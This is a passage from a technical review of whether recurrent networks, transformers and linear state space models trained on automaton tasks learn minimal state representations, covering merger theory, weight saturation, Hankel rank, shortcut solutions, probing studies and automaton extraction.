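The ratio P/D measures how steeply the outputs change between the two vectors. If the vectors only move directly towards or away from each other, as assumed in the model, D − r·P/D stays constant during training. Its value is A_high = D₀ − r·P₀/D₀, where the subscript 0 marks the start of training.

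The final distance follows from this. Once the outputs match the targets, P equals T, so D − r·T/D = A_high. Solving for D gives

D = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²), where A_low = √(r·T).

If the two histories need different outputs after some continuation in the data, T is positive and the final distance can't be zero. If their targets always agree, T is zero, and training can make the outputs agree by bringing the vectors together or by flattening the output functions so that the distance no longer matters. Training does both at once, and D and r·P/D fall by equal amounts because their difference is constant, so whichever started smaller reaches zero first. If D starts at 1 and r·P/D at 3, the vectors merge. If D starts at 3 and r·P/D at 1, the output functions become flat while D is still 2, and the network keeps two states for equivalent histories. A merger therefore requires A_low =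 0 and A_high < 0.

### Why short histories should stay apart

The sign of A_high depends on the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances between hidden vectors at each step. Small initial weights make G less than 1. Let m be the length of the shorter history, and n the length of the shortest continuation that follows both histories in the data. Then D₀ is roughly proportional to G^m, because both vectors have passed through at least m shrinking steps. P₀/D₀ is roughly proportional to G^n, because a difference between the vectors shrinks for another n steps before it reaches the output. Substituting these into A_high < 0 gives the merger condition of van Rossem and Saxe. Two histories merge if all N of their pairs of targets agree and

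C < N·G^(n−m),

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

In the parity experiments the data include the histories themselves, so n is 0 and the right-hand side is N/G^m. For a given N, this grows with m, so a pair merges only if *both* histories are long enough. If the threshold were m = 4, for instance, each of the 15 histories with fewer than four symbols would keep its own state. The theory thus predicts that training leaves redundant states even in a network that generalises perfectly. It also predicts that no states merge unless there is enough data (a large N) and the initial weights are small enough (a small G).

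However, N differs between pairs. If the data contain all bit strings up to some maximum length, each extra symbol in the longer history roughly halves the number of continuations, so longer pairs merge more easily only if G is below about one half. The main parity experiment meets this condition, since its initial weights shrink distances to about a tenth or less at each step.

The condition only concerns continuations in the training data, so it can hold for two inequivalent histories if none of them distinguishes the two. The mechanism that removes redundant states can then wrongly merge those histories. This may have happened in the networks of Michalenko and colleagues.

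### The parity experiments

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network on all bit strings of up to 10 symbols. Its 100 units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They used stochastic gradient descent with no added penalty, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. They treated two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was below 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors.

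The first automata had few states because small initial weights put all the hidden vectors close together. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training history. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings fell at all lengths at once, and the network stayed accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. The final automaton had far more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine. A general contraction of the hidden space can't explain the mergers, since the average distance between vectors never decreased during training.

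All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every future output, but this is expected when training error is almost zero. The network must then give clearly different outputs for odd and even histories, so it can hardly give them nearly identical vectors. Also, equal parity now guarantees equal parity later, so the result can't show whether mergers depend on future targets or only on the current one. The training data contain just over a million pairs with equal parity, so if the count comes from a single network, only about a tenth of them merged, and much of the redundancy remained.

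The other predictions could more easily have failed. Pairs with equal parity merged only when the shorter history reached a certain length, as the theory predicts. Even above that length, many pairs stayed apart, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough for the model to apply. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training data, but across a sharp boundary in these settings, networks went from keeping the complete tree to learning a finite automaton, and accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100 per cent. Gradient descent therefore does not always merge states, even when the architecture can represent a two-state solution.

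The two-vector model above doesn't explain why the automaton first grows into a tree. A second version lets the two vectors move at different speeds. A change to the recurrent weights acts once for every symbol in a history, so the vectors of longer histories should move faster. In this version, the vectors of equivalent histories can first move apart, because one moves faster than the other, and then merge. The trained network showed the same pattern, and pairs with a larger difference in length moved apart more often before merging.

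### Other tasks and a transformer

Parity is an unusually simple task, so van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with up to seven states. These are a better test because, unlike in parity, two histories can have the same correct output now and different ones later. The two report qualitatively similar results on these tasks, and also after replacing ReLU with tanh. Adding a jump to the output function, which breaks the assumption of continuity, made the dynamics noisier but did not stop the mergers.

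The results for transformers were mixed. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96 and counted distinct hidden vectors and distinct attention patterns during training. The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, as the number of states had in the recurrent networks, but the number of distinct hidden vectors did not clearly fall. They found the same contrast for modular addition. The counts are sensitive to the merge tolerance, and a considerably larger or smaller tolerance gave either one state or the maximum number throughout training.

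It is also unclear what merged attention patterns would mean for minimality. An attention pattern determines only which positions a transformer reads from, so it doesn't fix the future outputs as a recurrent network's hidden vector does. Two inputs with the same pattern can still supply different information. Van Rossem and Saxe say that how such mergers lead to an algorithm needs further study.

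They also acknowledge that the theory for recurrent networks has limits. It covers only pairs of histories whose vectors are close. It leaves out interactions across the whole dataset, the biases of particular architectures, noise and regularisation (penalties added to the loss). It also treats the vectors and output functions as independent, although in a real network they share weights. The linear approximation held fairly well in the parity network, where the linear term for pairs that merged was on average at least ten times as large as the next one. But an automaton may be the wrong description for a network that handles more complex or continuous data.

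### Growing weights

Merrill and Tsilivis had suggested a different reason for the loss of states, the growth of a network's weights. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, had already analysed the limit of this growth. In a simple recurrent network, each hidden coordinate is the tanh of a sum. If the sum is 0.3, the coordinate is about 0.29, and if the sum becomes ten times as large, the coordinate is about 0.995. As all the weights grow together, the network therefore approaches the saturated kind described earlier, which has finitely many states. Merrill proves that such networks can recognise exactly the languages that finite automata can. An LSTM can still count in the limit because its memory cell can keep adding or subtracting 1, so the number of its states grows with the length of the input.

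The usual losses for classification keep falling as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, so once it classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by scaling up its weights. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured the weights in 104 saved versions of T5, a language model from Google. The overall size of the weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps. They prove that if all the weights grow without limit at the same rate, the network approaches its *saturated* version, which is the limit it reaches when all its weights are multiplied by an ever larger factor.

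In practice, trained transformers approach this saturated limit to varying degrees. Merrill and colleagues tested this by multiplying the weights by 1,000 and measuring how much the internal vectors changed direction. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was at least 0.9. In RoBERTa's final layer it was only 0.65. Two kinds of small transformer they trained themselves reached 1.00.

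Saturation explains why a recurrent network might have finitely many states, but not why it would have the fewest possible. A fully saturated network can implement the four-state parity machine, with one coordinate for the parity and one for the last symbol, and larger weights will not reduce its states to two. Saturation can also separate equivalent histories. If a coordinate is slightly above zero after one history and slightly below zero after the other, scaling up the weights may push the two vectors to different corners.

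Saturation also cannot easily explain the mergers that van Rossem and Saxe observed, because ReLU units have no upper limit to saturate at, and increasing the outputs no longer reduces the squared error once they match the targets. The two mechanisms may well operate together in other networks. Noise can also cause saturation, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) found in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*. A little noise in the activation function pushed the units towards their limits, and the hidden vectors formed clusters like the states of an automaton.

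### The smallest linear machine

Linear recurrent networks allow much more precise results. At each step, such a network reads a number x and updates its state s to As + bx, where A is a matrix and b a vector. Its output is cs, where c is another vector. *State space models* such as Mamba use updates of this kind inside larger nonlinear networks.

The output is a weighted sum of past inputs. The weight on an input from j steps ago is g_j = cA^j b, and the list g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, the *impulse response*, fully describes what the network does. As in the earlier discussion of weighted automata, the size of a linear machine is the dimension of its state. To find the smallest possible dimension, one arranges the impulse response in a *Hankel matrix*, an infinite table whose entry in row i and column j is g_(i+j), with both counted from zero. For the impulse response 2, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, 17/16 and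 so on, the table begins like this:

| | Input of 1 just now | Input of 1, one step ago | Input of 1, two steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output now | 2 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Output one step later | 3/2 | 5/4 | 9/8 |
| Output two steps later | 5/4 | 9/8 | 17/16 |

Each column lists the present and future outputs after one history, with all other inputs set to zero. The third column is 3/2 times the second minus 1/2 times the first, and every later column follows from the two before it in the same way. The matrix therefore has only two independent columns, so its *rank* is 2. Two dimensions are enough for this behaviour, one for a running total of the inputs and one for a total that halves at every step.

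In general, the rank of the Hankel matrix is the smallest possible dimension. A linear network's list of future outputs is a fixed linear function of its state, so a network with d dimensions can't produce more than d independent columns. Conversely, the columns themselves can serve as states. A step without input moves each column to the next one, an input of 1 adds the first column, and the output is the top entry. The same construction turns Nerode classes into the states of the minimal automaton.

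### Small starting weights and low dimension

Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) asked whether gradient descent finds such a small machine in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*. In their set-up, a linear "teacher" network with a few dimensions labels sequences of length k, and a "student" with more than k dimensions learns from them. The loss depends only on g₀ to g_(k−1). A student this large can match all of these with any value of g_k, so zero loss doesn't guarantee correct outputs on longer sequences.

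Their theorem says that a student that reaches zero loss will match the teacher at *every* length, however many dimensions it has. It makes several assumptions:

- The matrix A is symmetric in both networks.
- The teacher is *balanced*, meaning that b and c contain the same numbers, and the student starts out balanced.
- The training length k is more than twice the teacher's dimension.
- The training data are unlimited, with uncorrelated inputs, and the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small.

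Because b and c play symmetric roles in the loss, a student that starts balanced stays balanced. In suitable coordinates, A is diagonal with entries a₁, a₂ and so on, and balance gives g_j = b₁²a₁^j + b₂²a₂^j + …, where the weights bᵢ² can't be negative. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, g_j is the average of the j-th power of a random variable that takes the value aᵢ with probability bᵢ². To show that the first few averages determine the rest, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues use a known result that if a random variable takes at most q values, the averages of its first 2q powers determine it completely. With q = 1, for example, the first two averages imply that the variance is zero, so the student's variable must be the same constant as the teacher's.

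For this restricted class, the theorem implies that the student's states are minimal as well as that its outputs are correct. Any student coordinate that receives input must share an entry aᵢ with the teacher. Coordinates with the same entry always vary in proportion to each other, so together they contribute only one direction. A student with 200 dimensions therefore never uses more directions than its teacher.

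However, the result depends mostly on the student starting with balanced weights. Gradient descent only preserves the balance, and the second part of the proof applies to any balanced student with zero loss, however it reached that point. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues partly justify assuming a balanced start by showing that small random weights tend to become nearly balanced early in training, because the difference between b and c shrinks while their sum grows. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) also finds that the task alone does not guarantee low-dimensional dynamics, since high-dimensional solutions can have arbitrarily low loss in its tasks. Whether low-dimensional dynamics emerge depends on how the task interacts with gradient descent from random Gaussian weights.

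The experiments of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues support the theorem's conclusion even where its assumptions don't hold. With a teacher of 5 dimensions and a student of 40, errors on longer sequences were low when the training length exceeded 10, twice the teacher's dimension, and high when it fell below. A similar threshold appeared with unbalanced networks, matrices that were not symmetric, limited data and a different optimiser. GRU networks also had a threshold, at about four times the teacher's dimension, but this is only indirect evidence that they learned a small state space, because the experiment measured outputs on longer sequences and not the dimension of the hidden states. An earlier paper, *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022), had proved a result only for teachers without memory.

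### A correct example that spoils the bias

With finite data, adding a single correctly labelled training sequence can make the low-dimensional bias fail, as Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels*. Their teacher adds up all earlier inputs and gives extra weight to the latest one. The student has a diagonal matrix A with entries a₁ to a_d, and every entry of b and c is fixed at 1. To match the teacher, the student needs one diagonal entry of A to be 1 and the others to be 0.

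Suppose the only training sequence is a 1 followed by six zeros. The student's output is then the sum of the sixth powers of the entries, and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent moves each entry at a rate proportional to its fifth power, so an entry twice as large as another moves 32 times as fast. If all the entries start near zero, the largest can grow to 1 while the rest hardly move, and the student matches the teacher almost perfectly. Researchers call this *greedy low-rank learning*.

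If the training set also includes a sequence with its 1 in the second-to-last place, the output for that sequence is the plain sum of the entries, so it pushes all of them up at the same rate, and the largest loses its advantage. Slutzky and colleagues prove that from some starting points, training still reaches zero loss but the student no longer matches the teacher. Wrong solutions of this kind are easy to construct. The entries 0.866, 0.866 and −0.733, with zeros elsewhere, fit both training sequences almost exactly, but they give an input from two steps ago about twice its correct weight.

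This is consistent with the theorem of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues, which requires every weight up to the training length to be correct. The student here is balanced and its matrix is symmetric, but the two training sequences constrain only g₁ and g₆. When the data don't determine every weight, a low-dimensional result depends on greedy learning, which in turn depends on which sequences are in the data.

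Slutzky and colleagues conclude more broadly that the bias of these models can't be toward the smallest machine, or toward the minimum of any other fixed measure of complexity. Suppose gradient descent always chose the simplest solution that fits the data. If the teacher's solution is the simplest fit for the first sequence, it is still the simplest after the second is added, because it fits both and new data can only rule out other solutions. Adding the second sequence should therefore have changed nothing.

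The proof covers only a narrow setting, and the set of starting points from which training fails may be very small. In simulations of the theorem's setting, the error rose from 0.0013 to 0.050, on a scale where a student that always outputs zero has an error of 1. When b and c were also trained and the data contained several sequences, the error rose from 0.19 to 16.6. Most of these results assume near-zero initial weights, whereas modern state space models often start from specially designed weights.

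### Short sequences and recent theory

Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026), in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, study linear models that learn to classify sequences under the exponential loss, which keeps the weights growing even after every example is classified correctly. For a sequence of length l, the weight on the first input is cA^(l−1)b, a product of l + 1 factors, so doubling all the parameters multiplies it by 2^(l+1). Outputs for long sequences can therefore grow much faster than those for short ones, and the loss on the long sequences soon becomes negligible. The shortest sequences then determine the direction in which the weights settle, while the long ones only have to be classified correctly.

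There are exceptions, because the fastest-growing terms can cancel along the path that training takes. Katzhendler and colleagues therefore rank examples by an *effective degree*, the power of the overall weight size with which an example's output actually grows. This degree can depend on the initial weights as well as the length. They assume that the loss goes to zero, the direction of the weights converges and every effective degree is a whole number. The final direction then satisfies the standard first-order conditions for the smallest weights that classify the lowest-degree examples by a fixed margin. A model with small weights can still have many state dimensions, so the theorem does not determine the size of the state space.

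Theory for nonlinear recurrent networks is less developed. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) presents what it describes as the first analytical treatment of their entire course of learning under gradient descent. But it restricts the recurrent matrix to low rank, so it doesn't explain why an unrestricted network would end up using few dimensions.

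## Transformers trained on automaton tasks

A recurrent network can run an automaton by updating its hidden state once per symbol. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the symbols it reads, so it can't work through a long sequence one transition at a time. Transformers still learn many automaton tasks almost perfectly. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains how a shallow network can do this.

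In the *simulation* task, the network reads T symbols and outputs the automaton's state after each one. Every state has its own output, so no two states are equivalent, and the automaton is minimal if all its states are reachable. A network with one layer per symbol could copy the recurrent solution, computing each state from the previous one. Liu and colleagues define a *shortcut solution* as a network that outputs the same states but whose depth grows more slowly than T. They look for shortcuts that don't rely on a lookup table of all possible inputs, which would qualify but be impractically wide.

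The shortcuts that transformers learn compute the correct state from an intermediate quantity, which often has more possible values than the automaton has states.

### Composing moves in a tree

Each input symbol defines a function that maps every state to a next state. In parity, 0 leaves both states alone and 1 swaps them. A string acts as the composition of its symbols' functions, and because composition is associative, the network can group the symbols in any way. With eight symbols, one layer composes neighbouring pairs, a second composes the pairs into fours, and a third joins the two fours. Applying the result to the start state gives the current state. A string of 100 symbols needs about 7 rounds of composition instead of 100 steps. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a depth proportional to log T for strings of length T and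 a width that grows at most with the square of the number of states.

The composed functions can far outnumber the states. Suppose that five cups stand in a row, each symbol rearranges them, and the task is to track a ball under one of the cups. The minimal automaton has five states, one for each position of the ball. But a string of moves can permute the cups in 120 ways. A network that composes a segment from the middle of the string has to distinguish all 120, because the ball could be anywhere when the segment begins. For any given starting position, each final position corresponds to 24 permutations. Such a network works with the classes in Myhill's version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem rather than Nerode's. An automaton with r states can have up to r^r of these classes, so five states allow up to 5⁵ = 3,125 if the moves need not be permutations.

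After l layers of the tree, each position holds the composition of at most the last 2^l symbols, so the middle layers do not hold states either. Two histories with the same recent symbols have the same representation at such a layer even if their states differ, while equivalent histories with different recent symbols may have different representations. Neither mismatch causes a wrong output, because later layers can still attend to earlier positions.

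### Counters and memory units

For many automata, the depth doesn't have to grow with T. A single layer can compute parity, because an attention head that weights all earlier positions equally can count the ones in a string, and the rest of the layer can work out whether the count is odd. A head that puts all its weight on one position can find the last symbol that wrote to a memory. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, modular counters and resettable memory units are enough to build any *solvable* automaton. They form a *cascade*, in which each machine reads the input symbol and the states of the machines before it. The length of the cascade depends on the automaton, not on T, so a transformer of constant depth can simulate it. However, the width may be very large. Liu and colleagues prove a bound that is doubly exponential in the number of states, and part of it grows with T because the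 network has to store the remainder for every possible count.

A cascade *covers* the original automaton, which means that each of its reachable states maps to one of the original's states. Several may map to the same one. Take three cups at positions 0, 1 and 2, with a ball under the cup at 0. The move *rotate* shifts each cup one place along, with the last going back to 0, and the move *flip* swaps the cups at 1 and 2. The minimal automaton has three states. A cascade for this task has one bit for whether the number of flips is odd, followed by a counter modulo 3. A rotation adds 1 to the counter if the number of flips so far is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. The two together give the ball's position:

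| Flips so far | Counter at 0 | Counter at 1 | Counter at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | position 0 | position 1 | position 2 |
| odd | position 0 | position 2 | position 1 |

The cascade uses six states to represent three. For example, the empty history and a single flip are equivalent because the ball is at 0 after both, but the cascade gives them different states.

Liu and colleagues found an even shallower shortcut for a "gridworld", in which a walker moves left or right along a row of squares and stays put if a wall is in the way. Two layers are enough, however long the row or the input. The network finds the last time the walker was at either end, then adds the net number of moves since then to that end's position to get the walker's current position.

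Other automata have no known shortcut of constant depth. The standard example is a machine whose moves generate all 60 even permutations of five objects, which no cascade of modular counters and memory units can reproduce. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers of constant depth and polynomial width can't simulate such a machine unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on, and NC¹ contains those that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with simpler gates. Researchers usually conjecture that the classes differ, in which case the tree's logarithmic depth is hard to improve on for these machines.

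### What training finds

These theorems establish which solutions exist, but not which ones gradient descent reaches. Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. They used at most a million random strings of 100 symbols, so the networks could have memorised only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For every automaton, some network reached over 99 per cent accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. The more complicated automata needed deeper networks, in line with the theory.

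The 99 per cent figure is from the best of 20 runs. Training was highly unstable, with identical set-ups giving very different results and accuracy sometimes falling as training continued. When the training data revealed only a small share of the states for permutations of five objects, transformers could also fail to find a good solution, while LSTMs remained accurate.

A network with 16 layers can't have made 100 state updates one after another, so the successful networks must have learned some kind of shortcut, though it is less clear which kind. In a gridworld network, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that average over all earlier positions, and others that pick out the walker's last visit to the left or right wall, as in their proof. But they don't claim that trained networks generally implement the constructions in the proofs, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

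### Parity by counting

Parity is the clearest example of how a shortcut creates redundant states. A string of 100 bits can contain from 0 to 100 ones, so a network that counts the ones and then looks up the parity has 51 internal states for *even* and 50 for *odd*, while the minimal automaton has one for each.

This redundancy is harmful because the network has to learn the right answer for each count separately. If each training string is 100 fair coin flips, the number of ones has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Only about 39 strings in a million have 70 or more ones, and a million strings will probably include none with 75 or more. Low counts are common early in a string, where the network must also give the parity. But if the network tracks the share of ones instead of their number, unusually low shares late in a string are rare too. A two-state machine has no such gaps in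 its training, because both of its states occur thousands of times.

Liu and colleagues found the failures one would expect if a transformer computes parity by counting ones. Accuracy fell as the proportion of ones moved away from the one half used in training, and it was lower for strings with unusual numbers of ones. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Unfamiliar position numbers explain only part of this drop, because randomly shifting the positions during training helped but did not eliminate it. LSTMs stayed perfect on all these tests. Vafa and colleagues would call it a compression error when a transformer mislabels a string with 80 ones, since it treats the string differently from an equivalent one with 50.

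More recent work has found such counts inside trained transformers. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies networks that read strings of two moves, r and s. In the successful networks, a linear regression on the vectors entering the last layer predicted the number of r's at odd positions, the number of r's at even positions, and the total number of s's, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). Probes for the parities of these counts did no better than chance until the final layer.

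An intervention confirmed that the network uses the counts. The experimenters took a second string that differed from the first in one odd and one even position, and copied its vectors for the odd positions into the first string's run. The output moved towards the answer for a string with only the odd change, and never towards the answer for one with only the even change. This result did not depend on which change came later, as it would have if each position had stored the product of all the moves so far. The same test met all 18 preregistered criteria on one new network and 14 of them on a second.

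Histories with the same parity but different counts therefore enter the last layer of these networks as different vectors. The last layer makes the parity readable but does not have to erase the counts.

### Two mechanisms for permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internals of language models that compose permutations of three or five objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of up to 100 permutations, with the cumulative product as the correct output at each position. The state is the arrangement of all the objects, not the position of a single one, so there are 6 states for three objects and 120 for five. Each composed permutation corresponds to exactly one state, so a network that composes the whole history has no duplicate states to merge.

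Li and colleagues compared several possible algorithms by the test results each should produce. In one test, they took two sequences that differed only in their first permutation. They ran the network on the second sequence but, at some layer, replaced its vectors for the first t positions with those from the first sequence. If the output switches to the first sequence's answer, the layers above still use these positions. They also trained linear probes at each layer to read the state and its parity, which is whether the number of two-object swaps needed to produce the state is even or odd.

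Li and colleagues found two groups of networks, and no sign of a network that updates the state step by step, one layer at a time. In the first group, a probe could read the states of histories whose length roughly doubled with each layer, as expected from composition in a tree. Networks in the second group first computed the parity of the state in a few early layers, using attention heads that attend almost only to odd permutations, and then computed the rest of the state by something like the tree. This resembles the bit and counter in the three-cup cascade. For three objects, the two parts have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, exactly one for each state. Li and colleagues caution that these traces are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm.

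Which mechanism a network learned depended partly on chance, and GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Training on parity first made networks more likely to learn the second mechanism. Networks that learned the first usually kept the right state on longer sequences. In networks that learned the second, the parity stayed correct up to greater lengths than the full state did, so parity and the rest of the state can fail separately.

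In a tree, the layer at which equivalent histories can first share a vector depends on their length. A product of 8 permutations is available after about three layers and a product of 64 after about six, so between those layers a short history and an equivalent long one have different vectors. The state is also harder to use because, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out, it moves to deeper layers as the input grows. If a state first appears in the sixth layer, the first five layers cannot use it at any later position.

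Even in the final layer, equivalent histories do not all end in the same vector. If they did, a network for three objects would produce only six different vectors. Six points span at most five dimensions, so the three leading principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) would account for at least 60 per cent of the variance. Li and colleagues plot vectors from one network of the first type along three principal components, which explain only 41.8 per cent of the variance. If these are the leading three, at least 30 per cent of the variance must lie between histories with the same product. This variation may include traces of the last symbol or the position, because each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. Van Rossem and Saxe's *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* likewise found that attention patterns merged while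 hidden vectors did not.

Another form of redundancy would be a separate mechanism for every input length. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, looked for it in over 200,000 training runs, mostly on addition modulo m. They measured the smallest dataset a network needed to learn each version of the task. Data on other lengths helped recurrent networks that had to output the running sum at every step, but helped transformers little or harmed them. The researchers conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. If so, a transformer may well represent equivalent histories of different lengths differently, but the experiments measured how much data the networks needed, not their internal representations.

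Ebrahimi and colleagues also describe the hidden state of a recurrent network as a *minimal* sufficient statistic, meaning the least information that determines the next output. But their equation only requires the state to be sufficient, so a recurrent network that stores its entire past also satisfies it.

### Writing the states down

Liu and colleagues made transformers behave like recurrent networks by training them with a scratchpad, where the network writes out each state before computing the next, and a bias that gives recent positions more attention. These networks kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of ones.

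If a transformer computes each state only from the last written state and the next symbol, the written state is the only information it carries forward from earlier steps. For parity, the state token can take only two values, whereas a count of the ones in a 100-symbol input can take 101. In that case, the minimal automaton is built into the text that the transformer learned to write.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied how transformers compute these written states (chain of thought means such intermediate steps). Their three tasks each have 60 states, and one task, based on the even permutations of five objects, has no known shortcut of constant depth. Most of the computation took place in the MLPs of the last few layers, which process each position separately. The last MLP accounted for 72 per cent of the increase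 in the correct state's score, and the researchers could assign 90 per cent of its neurons to particular states.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the sets of active neurons for pairs of prompts. For two prompts that lead to the same state, *compression* is the number of neurons active for both divided by the number active for at least one. For two prompts that lead to different states, *distinction* is 1 minus that ratio. Both measures averaged close to 1, and they conclude that the network has recovered the automaton.

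The compression score does show some merging, since each state can arise from 60 combinations of a previous state and a symbol, and the network activates nearly the same late neurons for all of them. But by then the scratchpad has already reduced the rest of the history to one token. Zhang and colleagues found that the network still answered almost perfectly when they corrupted earlier written states, but its accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent when they corrupted the last one. The score therefore measures merging across different last steps, not across long histories. It also covers only the active neurons in the late MLPs, and the full residual stream may still differ from prompt to prompt.

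Unlike an automaton, this network also became less accurate as sequences got longer. Zhang and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 20 symbols and counted an answer as correct only if every state was right. Its accuracy fell from 99 per cent at length 20 to 53 per cent at 23, 9 per cent at 25 and zero at 30, while an LSTM stayed at 100 per cent. The state transitions are the same at every length, so a likely reason is that the network loses track of its position in the input, because it has to find the next symbol by attention.

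### Extraction from transformers

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied the L*-based method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton in which each state has one output, which isn't limited to "yes" or "no". They used the vector just before the output layer as the network's state. They trained one-layer transformers on seven languages, three times each, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100.

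For the six languages other than parity, extraction returned exactly the target machine in 17 of 18 runs. As with recurrent networks, this doesn't show that the transformers had no duplicate states.

For parity, the method returned the correct two-state machine in two of the three runs, although the transformers had not learned the task. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and their accuracy at the end of the test strings was 46 per cent, no better than guessing. The method compares the network with the proposed machine on short strings first, and it found no disagreement before it stopped. An extracted minimal automaton may therefore describe a network's behaviour only on short strings. In the third run, the method ran out of time.

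Adriaensen and Maene also found conflation when they trained networks only on strings from the language. If a language has a dead state, these networks never saw a history that leads to it, so they had no data to distinguish such histories from others. For the language of strings that start with a 1, the extracted machine agreed perfectly with the transformer in all three runs but never matched the target, because the dead state was missing.

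### Linear recurrent networks

State space models and other linear recurrent networks are popular alternatives to transformers because their training can run in parallel. Each symbol applies a fixed linear map to the network's state and adds a constant. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that such a network can't pull the vectors of equivalent histories together in the directions that matter most.

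The proof uses a string that brings every state back to itself, such as 11 for parity. Over this string, the network's update has the form h → Ah + b. Suppose the update maps the vector c_g for each state g to itself, so that c_g = Ac_g + b. Subtracting the equations for two states gives A(c_g − c_g′) = c_g − c_g′. The matrix A therefore leaves every direction that separates two states unchanged, and an error in such a direction is the same size after the string as before it. For example, the linear parity machine that multiplies its state by −1 each time it reads a 1 turns an erroneous 1.1 into −1.1 and then back into 1.1, but never into 1. A nonlinear network's update can shrink errors around each state separately.

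Chung and colleagues extend the result to networks that use several vectors for the same state. The same argument applies to each state's average vector if the string preserves each state's distribution of vectors and the averages differ between states.

In their experiments, they trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and found the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was still at least 90 per cent. These are results for one-layer networks, from the best of 81 runs each:

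| Network | Update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | linear | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| Negative Mamba | linear | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | linear | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated RNN | linear | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

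Parity is a weak test because it has only two states, so an error can keep changing sign without ever crossing the boundary between them. On the permutation task, Chung and colleagues compared the average spread of the vectors within a state with the distance between the two closest states, both measured through the output layer. In the linear networks that learned the task, accuracy failed when the spread grew to about the same size as the distance. These networks start with nearly minimal clusters and gradually lose them. The theorem doesn't specify how soon this happens, and a two-layer token-gated network stayed accurate for the full 1,000 symbols on permutations.

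Other work compares these architectures by their outputs. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained networks on records of Python sessions that permute objects and occasionally reveal the state. A linear network that allows negative multipliers, like the −1 in the parity machine, generalised reliably from a few revealed states, while transformers failed even with many. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also tests hybrids, which mix attention with linear recurrent layers. Both papers measure accuracy, which can't distinguish a minimal state from a redundant one.

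The nonlinear networks in Chung and colleagues' experiments came closer to having one vector per state, but did not reach it. After a small random disturbance, their hidden vectors returned almost exactly to their original course within tens of steps. But the vectors for a single state remained spread out, mostly in directions that do not separate the states. Much of this spread may reflect the most recent symbols, as in Muškardin and colleagues' hand-built networks, which have a cluster for every combination of state and symbol.

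## Probes of models trained on board games

The permutation tasks in the previous section have at most 120 states, so researchers can list them all and look for each one in the network. A board game has far too many positions for that, so researchers instead train a probe for each square to predict what is on it from the network's activations. In the best-known case, such probes recover the Othello board almost perfectly from the activations of a transformer trained only on lists of moves.

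This is good evidence that the network represents different boards differently. A minimal network would also use the same representation for all move orders that lead to the same board, and for any boards that allow the same future moves. There is little evidence on whether the network does either.

### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its current colour.

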